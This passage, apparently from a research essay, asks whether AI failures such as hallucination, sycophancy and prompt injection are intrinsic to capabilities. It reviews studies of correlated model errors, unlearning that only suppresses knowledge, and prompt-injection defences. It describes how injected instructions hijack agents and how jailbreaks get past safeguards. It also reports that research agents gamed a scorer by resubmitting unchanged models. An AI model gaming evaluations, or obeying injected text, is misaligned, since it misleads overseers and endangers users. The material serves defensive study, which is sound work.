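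It is also hard to know which models are independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two, but separate training would be very unlikely to produce such a close match.

A newer legal benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), shows a similar pattern across 15 models and 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Their answers grouped by ability rather than by company. Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

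Nearly every model missed certain questions, for various reasons. Some were about a document that the prompt didn't include, and one depended on a court ruling issued after the models' training. In others, the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", and models chose a more specific option. One question contained a mistake, an answer that read "thirty percent (10%)". A law firm could address the first two causes by supplying the missing text, without changing the model.

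Programming tests can have faults of this kind too. In *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran one model each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI three times on the same 100 programming tasks and analysed 243 failures by hand. All three models failed most often at working out how to repair the code and least often at finding the fault. But some of the repairs counted as failures were correct, and the testing software had rejected them over superficial differences or undisclosed requirements. Including these would make a fault in the test look like a failure that recurs in three companies' models.

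### Hard questions or shared flaws?

Even on a sound test, models can fail together just because some questions are hard. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions that any model has a 10% chance of getting wrong, and 50 hard ones that it has a 90% chance of getting wrong. Each model would be wrong on half the questions overall. Two models with nothing else in common would both be wrong on 41% of the questions, compared with 25% if their errors were unrelated. The correlation between their errors would be 0.64, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always fail on the same questions.

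Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the two leaderboards and estimated a difficulty for each answer option. Adjusting for these difficulties substantially reduced the excess agreement between models and made it slightly negative for some pairs.

The adjustment may remove too much, however, because it infers difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model had learned the same falsehood, the question would look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the errors seemed almost unrelated, and the correlation appeared only as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they still found two groups of models that matched who had built them, not which subjects they were good at. They take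 this as evidence that some of the shared behaviour is real, but they couldn't tell whether the same was true on HELM.

One way around the problem is to measure difficulty without using the models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how two sentences relate, for instance whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and he used their disagreement to measure difficulty. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. He then shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, which preserved only the correlation due to difficulty. The average fell to 0.06, so what people find hard explains only a little of the original correlation.

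All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. In about half of the mistakes on those items, the models answered "contradiction" too readily. This looks like a real shared tendency, though the models and the annotators may also have understood "contradiction" differently.

### Counting independent models

An investigator who finds the same failure in three companies' models may be tempted to count it as three separate pieces of evidence. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much to discount them. Suppose the errors of n models all have the same variance, and every pair of models has the same correlation r. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of one model. For independent models it would be 1/n times, so the n models are worth

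effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, so the three count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the effective number above 1/0.77, or about 1.3.

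Spiro's three pairs had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, so assuming a single value causes little error. The error is larger when the correlations are very uneven. For example, if two models are copies of each other and a third is unrelated to them, the average correlation is one third and the formula gives 1.8 independent models instead of two. Kohli got an effective number of 2.18 for his nine models, and a method that doesn't assume equal correlations gave 2.16.

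A bigger problem with the 1.2 is that Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes and 0 for no). Two forecasts of the same question always share the outcome, and this alone can produce a high correlation between their errors. If two people each toss their own coin to choose between forecasting 30% and 70%, and half the questions turn out yes, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86, higher than the models' 0.77. The models' correlation is therefore poor evidence of a shared flaw. Better evidence is that all three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes, but the study can't separate their effects.

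Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, avoid this problem by scoring answers only as right or wrong. They had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.41 independent ones. In a group of six leading models, adjusting for how hard the cases were for weaker models barely changed the correlation.

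With so few errors, though, mistakes in the answer key could have a large effect, because three good models will all be marked wrong wherever the key is wrong. If the key were wrong in 4% of cases and each model independently misjudged 4%, each would score about 92%, and their measured errors would have a correlation of 0.46. An investigator should therefore have an expert check the key for the cases that all the models "failed" before concluding that the models share a flaw.

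Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. Their three leading models had an effective number of 1.41 and reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote, while a mixed group of eleven had an effective number of 3.83 and reached 91.5%.

### When the failure doesn't recur

If one model has the capability without the failure, the failure can't be necessary to the capability. So non-recurrence is stronger evidence than recurrence, just as one successful repair is stronger evidence than many unsuccessful ones. That model also gives an upper bound on F(S, c), provided S includes using it or building another like it.

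The evidence is clearest when the models differ only in their random seed, the number that determines a training run's random choices, such as the order of the examples. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, but on pairs that swapped the subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

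*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) attributes such results to underspecification. Different solutions do equally well on ordinary tests, and an arbitrary choice such as the seed determines which one training produces. The paper reports examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. It distinguishes these cases from failures that make every run worse in the same way.

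Retraining the worst copy of BERT with another seed could reduce its failure rate on swapped sentences from 100% to about 34%, with hardly any change in ordinary accuracy. Most of that failure was therefore fixable without new data or a new architecture. A 34% failure rate may still be too high, however. It also comes from the best of 100 copies, whose score may be partly luck, so a developer would need to retest that copy on new sentences.

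One right answer doesn't show that a model is free of a failure, because the model may have guessed. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Fifteen models guessing at random among four options would achieve about the same, 1 − 0.75^15 or 98.7%, so the result doesn't show that the models shared few failures. To show that a model doesn't share a failure, it has to keep getting questions of that kind right, preferably over repeated attempts, because its answers can vary from one attempt to the next.

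Most experiments that vary the random seed use models much smaller than commercial ones, and their results may not carry over to larger models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) examined 50 pretraining runs of models with up to 410 million parameters and found that training mostly went the same way, with a few outliers. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), benchmark scores varied a lot across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when the order of the data stayed the same. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models grew more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. A failure that appears in only some small models could therefore appear in all large ones.

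### Isolating the cause

To find out which shared ingredient causes a failure, researchers have to change one ingredient and hold the others fixed. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this for 32 human-like biases. One is anchoring, in which asking "Do you intend to allocate more than 74%?" shifts the amount a model recommends. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds for every combination.

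The patterns of bias followed the pretrained model more than the fine-tuning data, and the same was true of Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fine-tuned. Replacing the fine-tuning data is therefore unlikely to remove such biases. But some biases varied considerably with the seed, so a single run could have been misleading. The experiment also can't show which aspect of pretraining mattered, because OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and data.

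Holding the architecture fixed removes that ambiguity. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) did this for 150 models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They found that the individual pretraining run mostly determined which prompts got past a model's safeguards, while the data strongly affected how often the safeguards failed. So whether a failure "recurs" can depend on whether one compares individual prompts or overall rates. Jeon and colleagues' experiment on the reversal curse instead kept the data the same and compared two architectures.

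Outsiders who can't retrain a commercial model can still compare its responses with those of other models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed responses from 38 models to the same open-ended prompts. Texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together, so the space saved indicates how alike two models are. Pairs that were less alike shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after adjusting for capability and similarity of meaning. The association was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.22, and it ran slightly the other way unless the researchers first removed the effect of how often each character appeared. The study can't establish that building models differently would make them fail together less often.

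The comparisons below would help separate the possible causes of a particular failure.

| Suspected cause | What to change | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in one training run | Random seed | Data, objective and architecture |
| Training data | The text, including any written by other models | Objective, architecture and size |
| Architecture | The type of network | Data and, as far as possible, the objective |
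| Missing information | The documents in the prompt | The model and the question |
| A faulty test | The answer key, after an expert has checked it | The model's answers |

The last two comparisons require no training and may take only an afternoon, so an investigator should start with them.

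## Does the failure survive targeted mitigation?

In principle, one targeted mitigation that works at full capability outweighs any number of failed ones. In practice, a mitigation can look successful because the test was too short or too similar to the training material, or because training hid the failure without removing it. And if a developer has tried for two years to fix a failure without success, that is surely some evidence that the failure is intrinsic.

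### Ten failures and a search for fixes

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train away ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). A team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure in a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

Other agents first surveyed the research literature. For up to 48 hours, each agent in the team then repeatedly chose a training method, described it in writing before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see one another's scores and code. The rules barred them from training on benchmark questions or copying answers from a stronger model, and a monitoring model read each method's code before it ran.

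The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed. For example, if a model goes from honest in 40% of cases to honest in 88%, the method has closed 48 of the 60 missing points, or 80% of the gap, though the model is still dishonest in 12% of cases. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the scoring program combined their scores with a geometric mean, which penalises a poor result on even one benchmark. Closing 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps gives a score of 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%, and leaving one gap untouched gives zero.

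The program also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. These tests had only 200 to 300 questions each, so a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count. Passing therefore rules out a collapse in capability but not a moderate loss.

The table gives the best accepted result for each failure, from an earlier version of the report by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

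| Failure | What the model does wrong | Methods tried | Gap closed | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 44 | 96% | 4% |
| Deception | Contradicts its own belief under pressure | 163 | 82% | 18% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data | 151 | 79% | 21% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 152 | 67% | 33% |
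| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 170 | 60% | 40% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 209 | 57% | 43% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 162 | 41% | 59% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a supplied document doesn't support | 200 | 40% | 60% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 188 | 39% | 61% |
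| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's stated belief | 221 | 26% | 74% |

Mitigation reduced every failure, but for four of them more than half the gap remained. Sycophancy improved the least, with the winning method scoring 26% overall. That method closed 68% of the gap on a benchmark about giving feedback and 33% on another, so it must have closed less than 10% on the third.

### Did the fixes carry over?

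Each of the ten failures had one further benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and tries to provoke the bad behaviour over a simulated conversation of one, three or five turns. The trained models did better on almost every failure and conversation length. The improvements also held when the researchers applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

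For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours on each proposal, covering seven of the ten failures. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, averaged over several runs, while six human proposals closed an average of 20%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the agents' figure is for the best of many attempts, while the researchers had one attempt per idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result. Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human proposal.

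The human results illustrate that a failed fix is weak evidence that a failure is intrinsic. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal both passed the capability check and scored above zero. One of the three was reward hacking, the most fixable failure in the study. All five expert proposals for it failed, but the agents closed 96% of the gap.

### Limits of the study

The deception result looks weaker in conversation. Petri rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (best) to 10. In three-turn conversations, the winning method lowered the average score from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28% of the way to a perfect score, compared with 82% on the benchmarks. The two measures agree much better on prompt injection, where the Petri score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the way.

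The models in these tests had at most 14 billion parameters, but Chen and colleagues ran one experiment at commercial scale. In it, Claude Sonnet 5 looked for training data to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best set of roughly 2,400 examples had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the agents were optimising the Petri score itself, so the 65% figure may overstate how well their method works.

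The choice of failures also favoured successful mitigation. Each one had to have public benchmarks, which excluded failures too new or rare for anyone to have built a test. The researchers also left out any benchmark on which the model scored below 5%, since the model might lack the required ability. That makes sense in a study of training methods, but it removes some of the cases most likely to be intrinsic.

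Two names in the table can also mislead. "Hallucination" here means going beyond a document the model has been given. A model can avoid that by sticking to the document, but this doesn't help when it is asked for a birthday it never learned or cites a court case from memory. The "prompt injection" benchmarks use attacks written in advance, which are an easier test than the human attackers in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues.

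### Removed or only suppressed?

Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their fixes would last through extensive later training on other tasks. The fixes might not last, because training can suppress a behaviour without removing what produces it, and the behaviour may then return with further training. A test of only the model's answers can't distinguish suppression from removal.

The clearest evidence comes from research on unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) used facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. The model recovered at least 88% of its original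 accuracy on that fifth, so most of the knowledge must still have been in its parameters.

An experiment of this kind needs a control, because the retraining might have taught the model something useful for the test. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) provided one in *From Dormant to Deleted*, using small image classifiers. They made the models unlearn a set of unusual pictures, such as atypical aeroplanes, which lowered accuracy on those pictures to about 50%. Further training on only the other pictures raised it to nearly 100%. A model trained from scratch without the unusual pictures stayed at 50% after the same further training, so the knowledge that returned was left over from the original training.

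Even when a mitigation makes a model's outputs look perfect, the underlying capability may remain. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on English and Korean, then trained them to match the outputs of a model that had seen only English. The outputs became almost identical, but when the researchers trained both kinds of model on Korean, the ones that had once known Korean learned it much faster.

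*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Luo and colleagues trained small models on an artificial language with known grammatical rules, then continued training on text that used only half of the rules. The models soon almost stopped using the omitted rules in their writing. They could still interpret those rules in a prompt, and lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training. A model trained on two languages and then on only one showed a similar pattern. Developers usually stop training when the tests look good. On this account, the behaviour has been suppressed by then, but what supports it is still intact.

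### What brings it back

Researchers disagree about which later training is most likely to undo a fix. *BLUR* (2025), an unlearning benchmark, found that training on harmless text restores more knowledge when the text overlaps more with the material the model was meant to forget. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that this comparison was unfair because some of the overlapping datasets were larger, so models were trained on them for more steps. When they equalised the number of steps, most of the advantage disappeared. On one benchmark, meaningless filler text restored about as much knowledge as the overlapping text.

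Yoon and colleagues think similar wording matters more. They had a model unlearn the names of ten fictitious authors, then retrained it on one of two sets of questions. Questions asking for other authors' names, phrased in the same way, brought back the forgotten names. Questions on other facts about the forgotten authors had much less effect, and none with one unlearning method. When the researchers paraphrased the questions in many ways before unlearning, the names were much less likely to return.

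A failure that returns after mitigation is not necessarily intrinsic. Lee and colleagues also took a model that had undergone unlearning and trained a new, randomly initialised network to imitate it. The new network kept the wanted abilities and was much slower to relearn the unwanted ones, in some cases almost as slow as a model that had never had them. Fine-tuning had only suppressed the knowledge, but training a new network came close to removing it. A variant that takes less compute partly scrambles the old network instead of starting afresh. It matched a model trained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% as much compute.

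Suppressing a failure is enough for practical purposes if nobody will train the model again and the failure stays below the tolerable rate in use. If customers can fine-tune the model, or the developer updates it every month, the company should treat the fix as temporary until tests show otherwise.

It is less clear how far these results apply to failures that aren't stored knowledge. Sycophancy is a learned behavior, so training against it could well suppress it but leave it recoverable. Miscounting letters is more like a missing skill, so a fix adds the skill to the model, and later training could erase it.

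### A fair test of a fix

The test needs fresh cases, because choosing the best of many attempts also selects for luck. Suppose 150 methods all leave a true failure rate of 2%, and the developer tests each on 100 cases. Each method has a 0.98^100, or about 13%, chance of showing no failures, so around 20 of them would look perfect. Chen and colleagues caught the agents in their study cheating in 2.4% of runs, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Retesting the chosen method on cases that weren't used to choose it removes the advantage it got from luck.

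Changing the wording and format of the test cases is just as important. When Chen and colleagues had a team optimise for a single prompt injection benchmark, the team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 2% of one gap and widened the other by 12%. The method had fixed the model's response to one style of attack. A tester should therefore paraphrase the cases, move them into other kinds of document, and spread them over several turns of conversation.

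To check for suppression, the tester can briefly fine-tune a copy of the model on harmless data and run the test again. The data should include some examples unrelated to the failure and some that resemble it in wording. If possible, the tester should also give the same training to a model that never had the failure, as in the experiment by Siddiqui and colleagues. Customers who can't fine-tune the model can at least repeat the test after every update.

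The number of trials determines how low a failure rate the test can establish. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 1%, since a model with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time. The law firm that tolerates invented citations on 2% of questions needs 150 clean trials. It would need 3,000 if it tolerated a rate of one in a thousand, and three million if it tolerated one in a million. If one trial fails, the firm needs about 475 trials in total, instead of 300, to rule out a rate above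 1%.

The benchmarks Chen and colleagues used averaged about 200 cases, so even a perfect score on one would have been compatible with a failure rate of 1.5%.

The rule assumes independent trials drawn from the model's real use. Ten rewordings of each of 30 cases make 300 trials, but they count as only 30 if the model's answer depends on the case and not the wording. A model that fails on 5% of cases would then pass the test 21% of the time. The rule also doesn't apply to an attacker, who won't choose prompts at random.

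### How much should failed attempts count?

Failed attempts to fix a failure are evidence that it is intrinsic, and the strength of that evidence depends mostly on how different the attempts were from one another. Suppose an investigator thinks a failure is equally likely to be fixable or intrinsic within some scope, and that each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success if the failure is fixable. After 20 failed attempts, the probability that it is fixable drops from 50% to about 11%. But if the 20 attempts were variations on one idea and would all have succeeded or failed together, they count as one attempt, and the probability drops only to about 47%.

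Chen and colleagues' work on sycophancy illustrates the difference. They repeated the search while restricting the kind of training the agents could use, and each search produced at least 150 methods.

| Training allowed | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Imitating example answers, with any data the agents could construct | 4.5% |
| Imitating example answers, from public datasets only | 6.0% |
| Imitation plus matching the probabilities of a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
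| Any method | 26.4% |

The search in the top row tried the most methods of the four and did worst. Allowing one more kind of training objective quadrupled the result, but someone who had seen only the first search could easily have concluded that sycophancy was close to intrinsic in this model. Each kind of search was run only once, so the small difference between the top two rows may be chance.

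Even the unrestricted search was less varied than its 221 methods suggest, because 98% of the proposals were variations on training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The remaining 74% of the gap is therefore weak evidence that sycophancy is intrinsic. Similarly, the early failures to fix the reversal curse were weak evidence that it was intrinsic, because none of those attempts included training on reversed text.

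Attempted fixes that take little time or compute explore only the part of S that needs little of either. Two hundred failed attempts of 30 minutes each are weak evidence about whether a new pretraining run would work. Some model failures may also appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes every attempted fix slow to test. An investigator who reports failed attempts should therefore list how many were made, the kinds of change tried, and the time and compute used on each kind.

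The record on prompt injection is fairly strong evidence that the failure is intrinsic. Competing companies with large budgets and good commercial reasons to succeed have worked on it for years, and people still break every model they test thoroughly. But most of those companies build the same general kind of model, and their efforts have lowered the rate of successful attacks, though not to zero. Some current models may already be good enough for a company that could tolerate one successful attack in a hundred attempts. For a company that can't tolerate any, the years of work without a complete fix are a good reason to limit what the agent can do rather than wait for a better-trained model.

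## Does removing the failure cost the capability?

The four markers are only indirect evidence that a failure is intrinsic to a capability. An investigator can also test this more directly by applying a mitigation that works and measuring how much of the capability remains.

### Plotting failure against capability

We can plot each version of the system as a point, with capability on the horizontal axis and failure rate on the vertical axis. The best versions lie towards the bottom right. A mitigation that reduces failures without reducing capability moves the point straight down, while one that also reduces capability moves it down and to the left.

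In the law firm example, the unmodified model answers 70% of questions correctly and invents citations in 12%. Fine-tuning reduces invented citations to 6% and leaves accuracy at 70%. Asking the model to give citations only when it is certain reduces them to 5%, but accuracy falls to 60%.

Random refusal is a useful baseline for judging a mitigation. If the firm's model refused half of all questions at random, it would give 35% right answers and 6% invented citations. Random refusal lowers both rates by the same proportion, so it moves the point along a straight line towards zero on both axes. A mitigation that lands on or above that line is no better than random refusal. At 60% right answers, the line is at 10.3% invented citations, so if a prompt achieves 5%, its refusals are much better targeted than random ones.

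The lowest points at each level of capability form a boundary, which is an upper bound on F. Where the boundary is nearly flat, every method tried so far loses a lot of capability for a small drop in failures, but an untried method could still produce fewer failures at the same level of capability.

### Why a useful agent follows instructions it finds

The strongest case that prompt injection is intrinsic doesn't depend on how language models are built. It would apply to a human assistant too.

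1. People give agents tasks without spelling out every step, since otherwise the agent would save them little work.
2. The agent therefore has to learn some steps from what it reads along the way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example of learning from a web page how to use an API, the interface through which one program calls another.
3. Those steps are instructions, so the agent has to act on instructions in outside text.
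4. Attackers can put instructions in the same kinds of text.
5. Nothing reliably separates the attackers' instructions from the useful ones.

If all five hold, a model loses part of its usefulness if it ignores every instruction in outside text, but it will sometimes obey an attacker if it follows some of them. Asking whether a piece of text changed the model's behaviour doesn't help, because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, retrieving material has little value if it doesn't influence the answer.

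The first four premises are hard to dispute, but AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, hardly tests them. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of its 97 tasks required an agent to change its plan because of something it read. A defence can do well on such a test by ignoring all outside instructions. *AgentDyn* introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks in which the agent always needs at least one helpful outside instruction, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. The table gives some of the paper's results with GPT-4o.

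| Defence | What it does | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text with special delimiters | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| DRIFT | Checks actions against a plan based on the request, with some updates | 30.0% | 0.83% |
| ProtectAI | Removes text that a classifier flags | 0% | 0.85% |
| CaMeL | Turns the request into a fixed program before reading anything | 0% | 0% |

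CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo while still completing many tasks. Here it completed none, like a model that never answers. The ProtectAI filter was worse than switching the agent off, because it also completed no tasks but still let a few attacks through.

### Limits outside the model

Wording alone may not separate useful instructions from hostile ones, but a system can also consider where the text came from and which actions the text would be allowed to trigger. The premise that nothing separates them is therefore the weakest.

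*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. In one design, the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads anything. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to their boss, an instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a recipient, though it can still change what the email says.

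These designs limit what an agent can do. In the safest design Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for a coding agent, a second model without access to tools reads outside documentation and reduces it to a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of perhaps 30 characters at most. The coding agent never sees the explanations or the example code, which a programmer would often want most. David C recommends a simpler rule from a discussion on social media, that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. According to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, the person who proposed the rule accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

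Later work has reduced the loss of capability. In *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads the user's request before the agent sees any outside text, and decides where each sensitive value, such as a payment's recipient, may come from. Ordinary software then checks every action against those rules. If the user asks the agent to send a summary back to Lily, the agent may take her address from an email that the mail system has authenticated as Lily's, but not from a web page.

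With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, ROPE cut successful attacks from 49.6% to 0.3%, and DRIFT cut them to 3.2%. When not under attack, the agent completed 46.7% of tasks with no defence, 36.7% with ROPE and 18.3% with DRIFT. So about two thirds of the capability lost under DRIFT was due to DRIFT and not to the problem itself. The gap between ROPE and no defence is six tasks out of 60, too few to measure the loss precisely. Three of the five researchers behind ROPE also helped create AgentDyn, so they knew what it would test. But *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, also reports few successful attacks on AgentDyn with little loss of useful work. Its method looks for the text that caused an unexpected action and removes that text only if another model judges it malicious, so the method offers no guarantee.

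Ma and colleagues also examined the tasks that failed when there was no attack. Across two benchmarks and several models, 96 of the failed tasks included an action that ROPE had blocked. In 10 of them, ROPE was too strict about wording, for example when the agent rephrased the title of an event. In three, its rule was tighter than the task needed. In the other 83, the right value appeared only in text that an attacker could have written.

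One user, for instance, asked the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it as the bill instructed. ROPE refused to pay because the account number was only in the bill, and an attacker able to alter the bill could have replaced the number. Here the failure does seem inseparable from the capability, at least until the company gives the agent another way to check the number. But this is true in far fewer cases than one would expect from the claim that "agents must follow instructions they find."

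### Obeying, processing and ignoring

A defence can also seem to leave a model's capabilities intact because the test doesn't measure what the defence removes. Most tests of prompt injection only measure whether the model obeyed the injected text. If the task is to translate a document, a model passes whether it translates the injected sentence or silently leaves it out.

*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, June 2026) introduced SecFid, a benchmark that separates these cases. In one example, the task is to list every university in a text that contains the injected sentence "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that obeys the sentence answers "California", one that processes it as data adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out.

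The benchmark has 1,168 such examples. Hermon and colleagues define security as the share of cases in which the model doesn't obey, and fidelity as the share in which it doesn't ignore. None of the 48 configurations they tested scored high on both. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest fidelity, 96.5%, but its security was only 47.8%. With SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer the user's instructions to injected ones, Llama's security rose to 99.3% and its fidelity fell to 71.0%.

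Two defences for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B show what the usual tests miss. DefensiveTokens adds a few specially trained tokens to the prompt.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Obeyed | Ignored | Processed as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because a model can both obey a sentence and process it, and some outputs fit no category. The two defences stop attacks almost equally well. But with DefensiveTokens, the model left out the injected text more than half the time, even though these tasks required it.

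The definition of fidelity exaggerates the trade-off, however, because it counts a sentence as not ignored even when the model obeys it. A hijacked model can therefore score as faithful. SecAlign raised the share of text that Llama 3.1 8B processed as data from 50.2% to 67.0%, while nearly eliminating obedience. The undefended model had obeyed most of the text that the defended model ignored. DefensiveTokens did impair the capability, lowering the share processed as data by 12.5 percentage points.

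Some of SecAlign's omissions were also avoidable. Hermon and colleagues trained the 8B version further on 2,894 pairs of answers, which taught it to prefer processing injected text over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. On editing tasks, which this training did not include, the share of injected text it ignored fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and it still obeyed only about 1% of the time. The original method had taught the model not to obey injected text without teaching it what to do instead. But all the injected sentences were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapts to the retrained model might do better.

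When a system can't tell whether a sentence is hostile, the company still has to decide whether to keep it. Hermon and colleagues show that the system should drop the sentence if the probability that it is hostile exceeds

cost of dropping a harmless sentence / (cost of dropping a harmless sentence + cost of obeying a hostile one)

If obeying a hostile instruction is 99 times as bad for a payments agent as a needless omission, the agent should drop anything with more than a 1% chance of being hostile. That threshold rises to 90% for a translation service if a needless omission is nine times as bad as obeying.

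### When the scoring creates the cost

In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple mitigation for hallucination on four leading models, using the SimpleQA questions. Each model answers every question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise it says "I don't know". The wrong-answer figures in the table are calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty for errors.

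| Model | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who chose models by accuracy alone would reject it. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, but it avoided about four wrong answers for every right answer it lost. If it had refused questions at random until its accuracy fell to 0.42, it would still have answered about 38% of questions wrongly, instead of 14%. The check is worth using whenever a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good.

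Kalai and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the scoring rule stated in each question. When only right answers counted, so the model should make its best guess, the mitigation raised GPT-5's accuracy from 0.50 to 0.51. The other three models also gained one or two percentage points.

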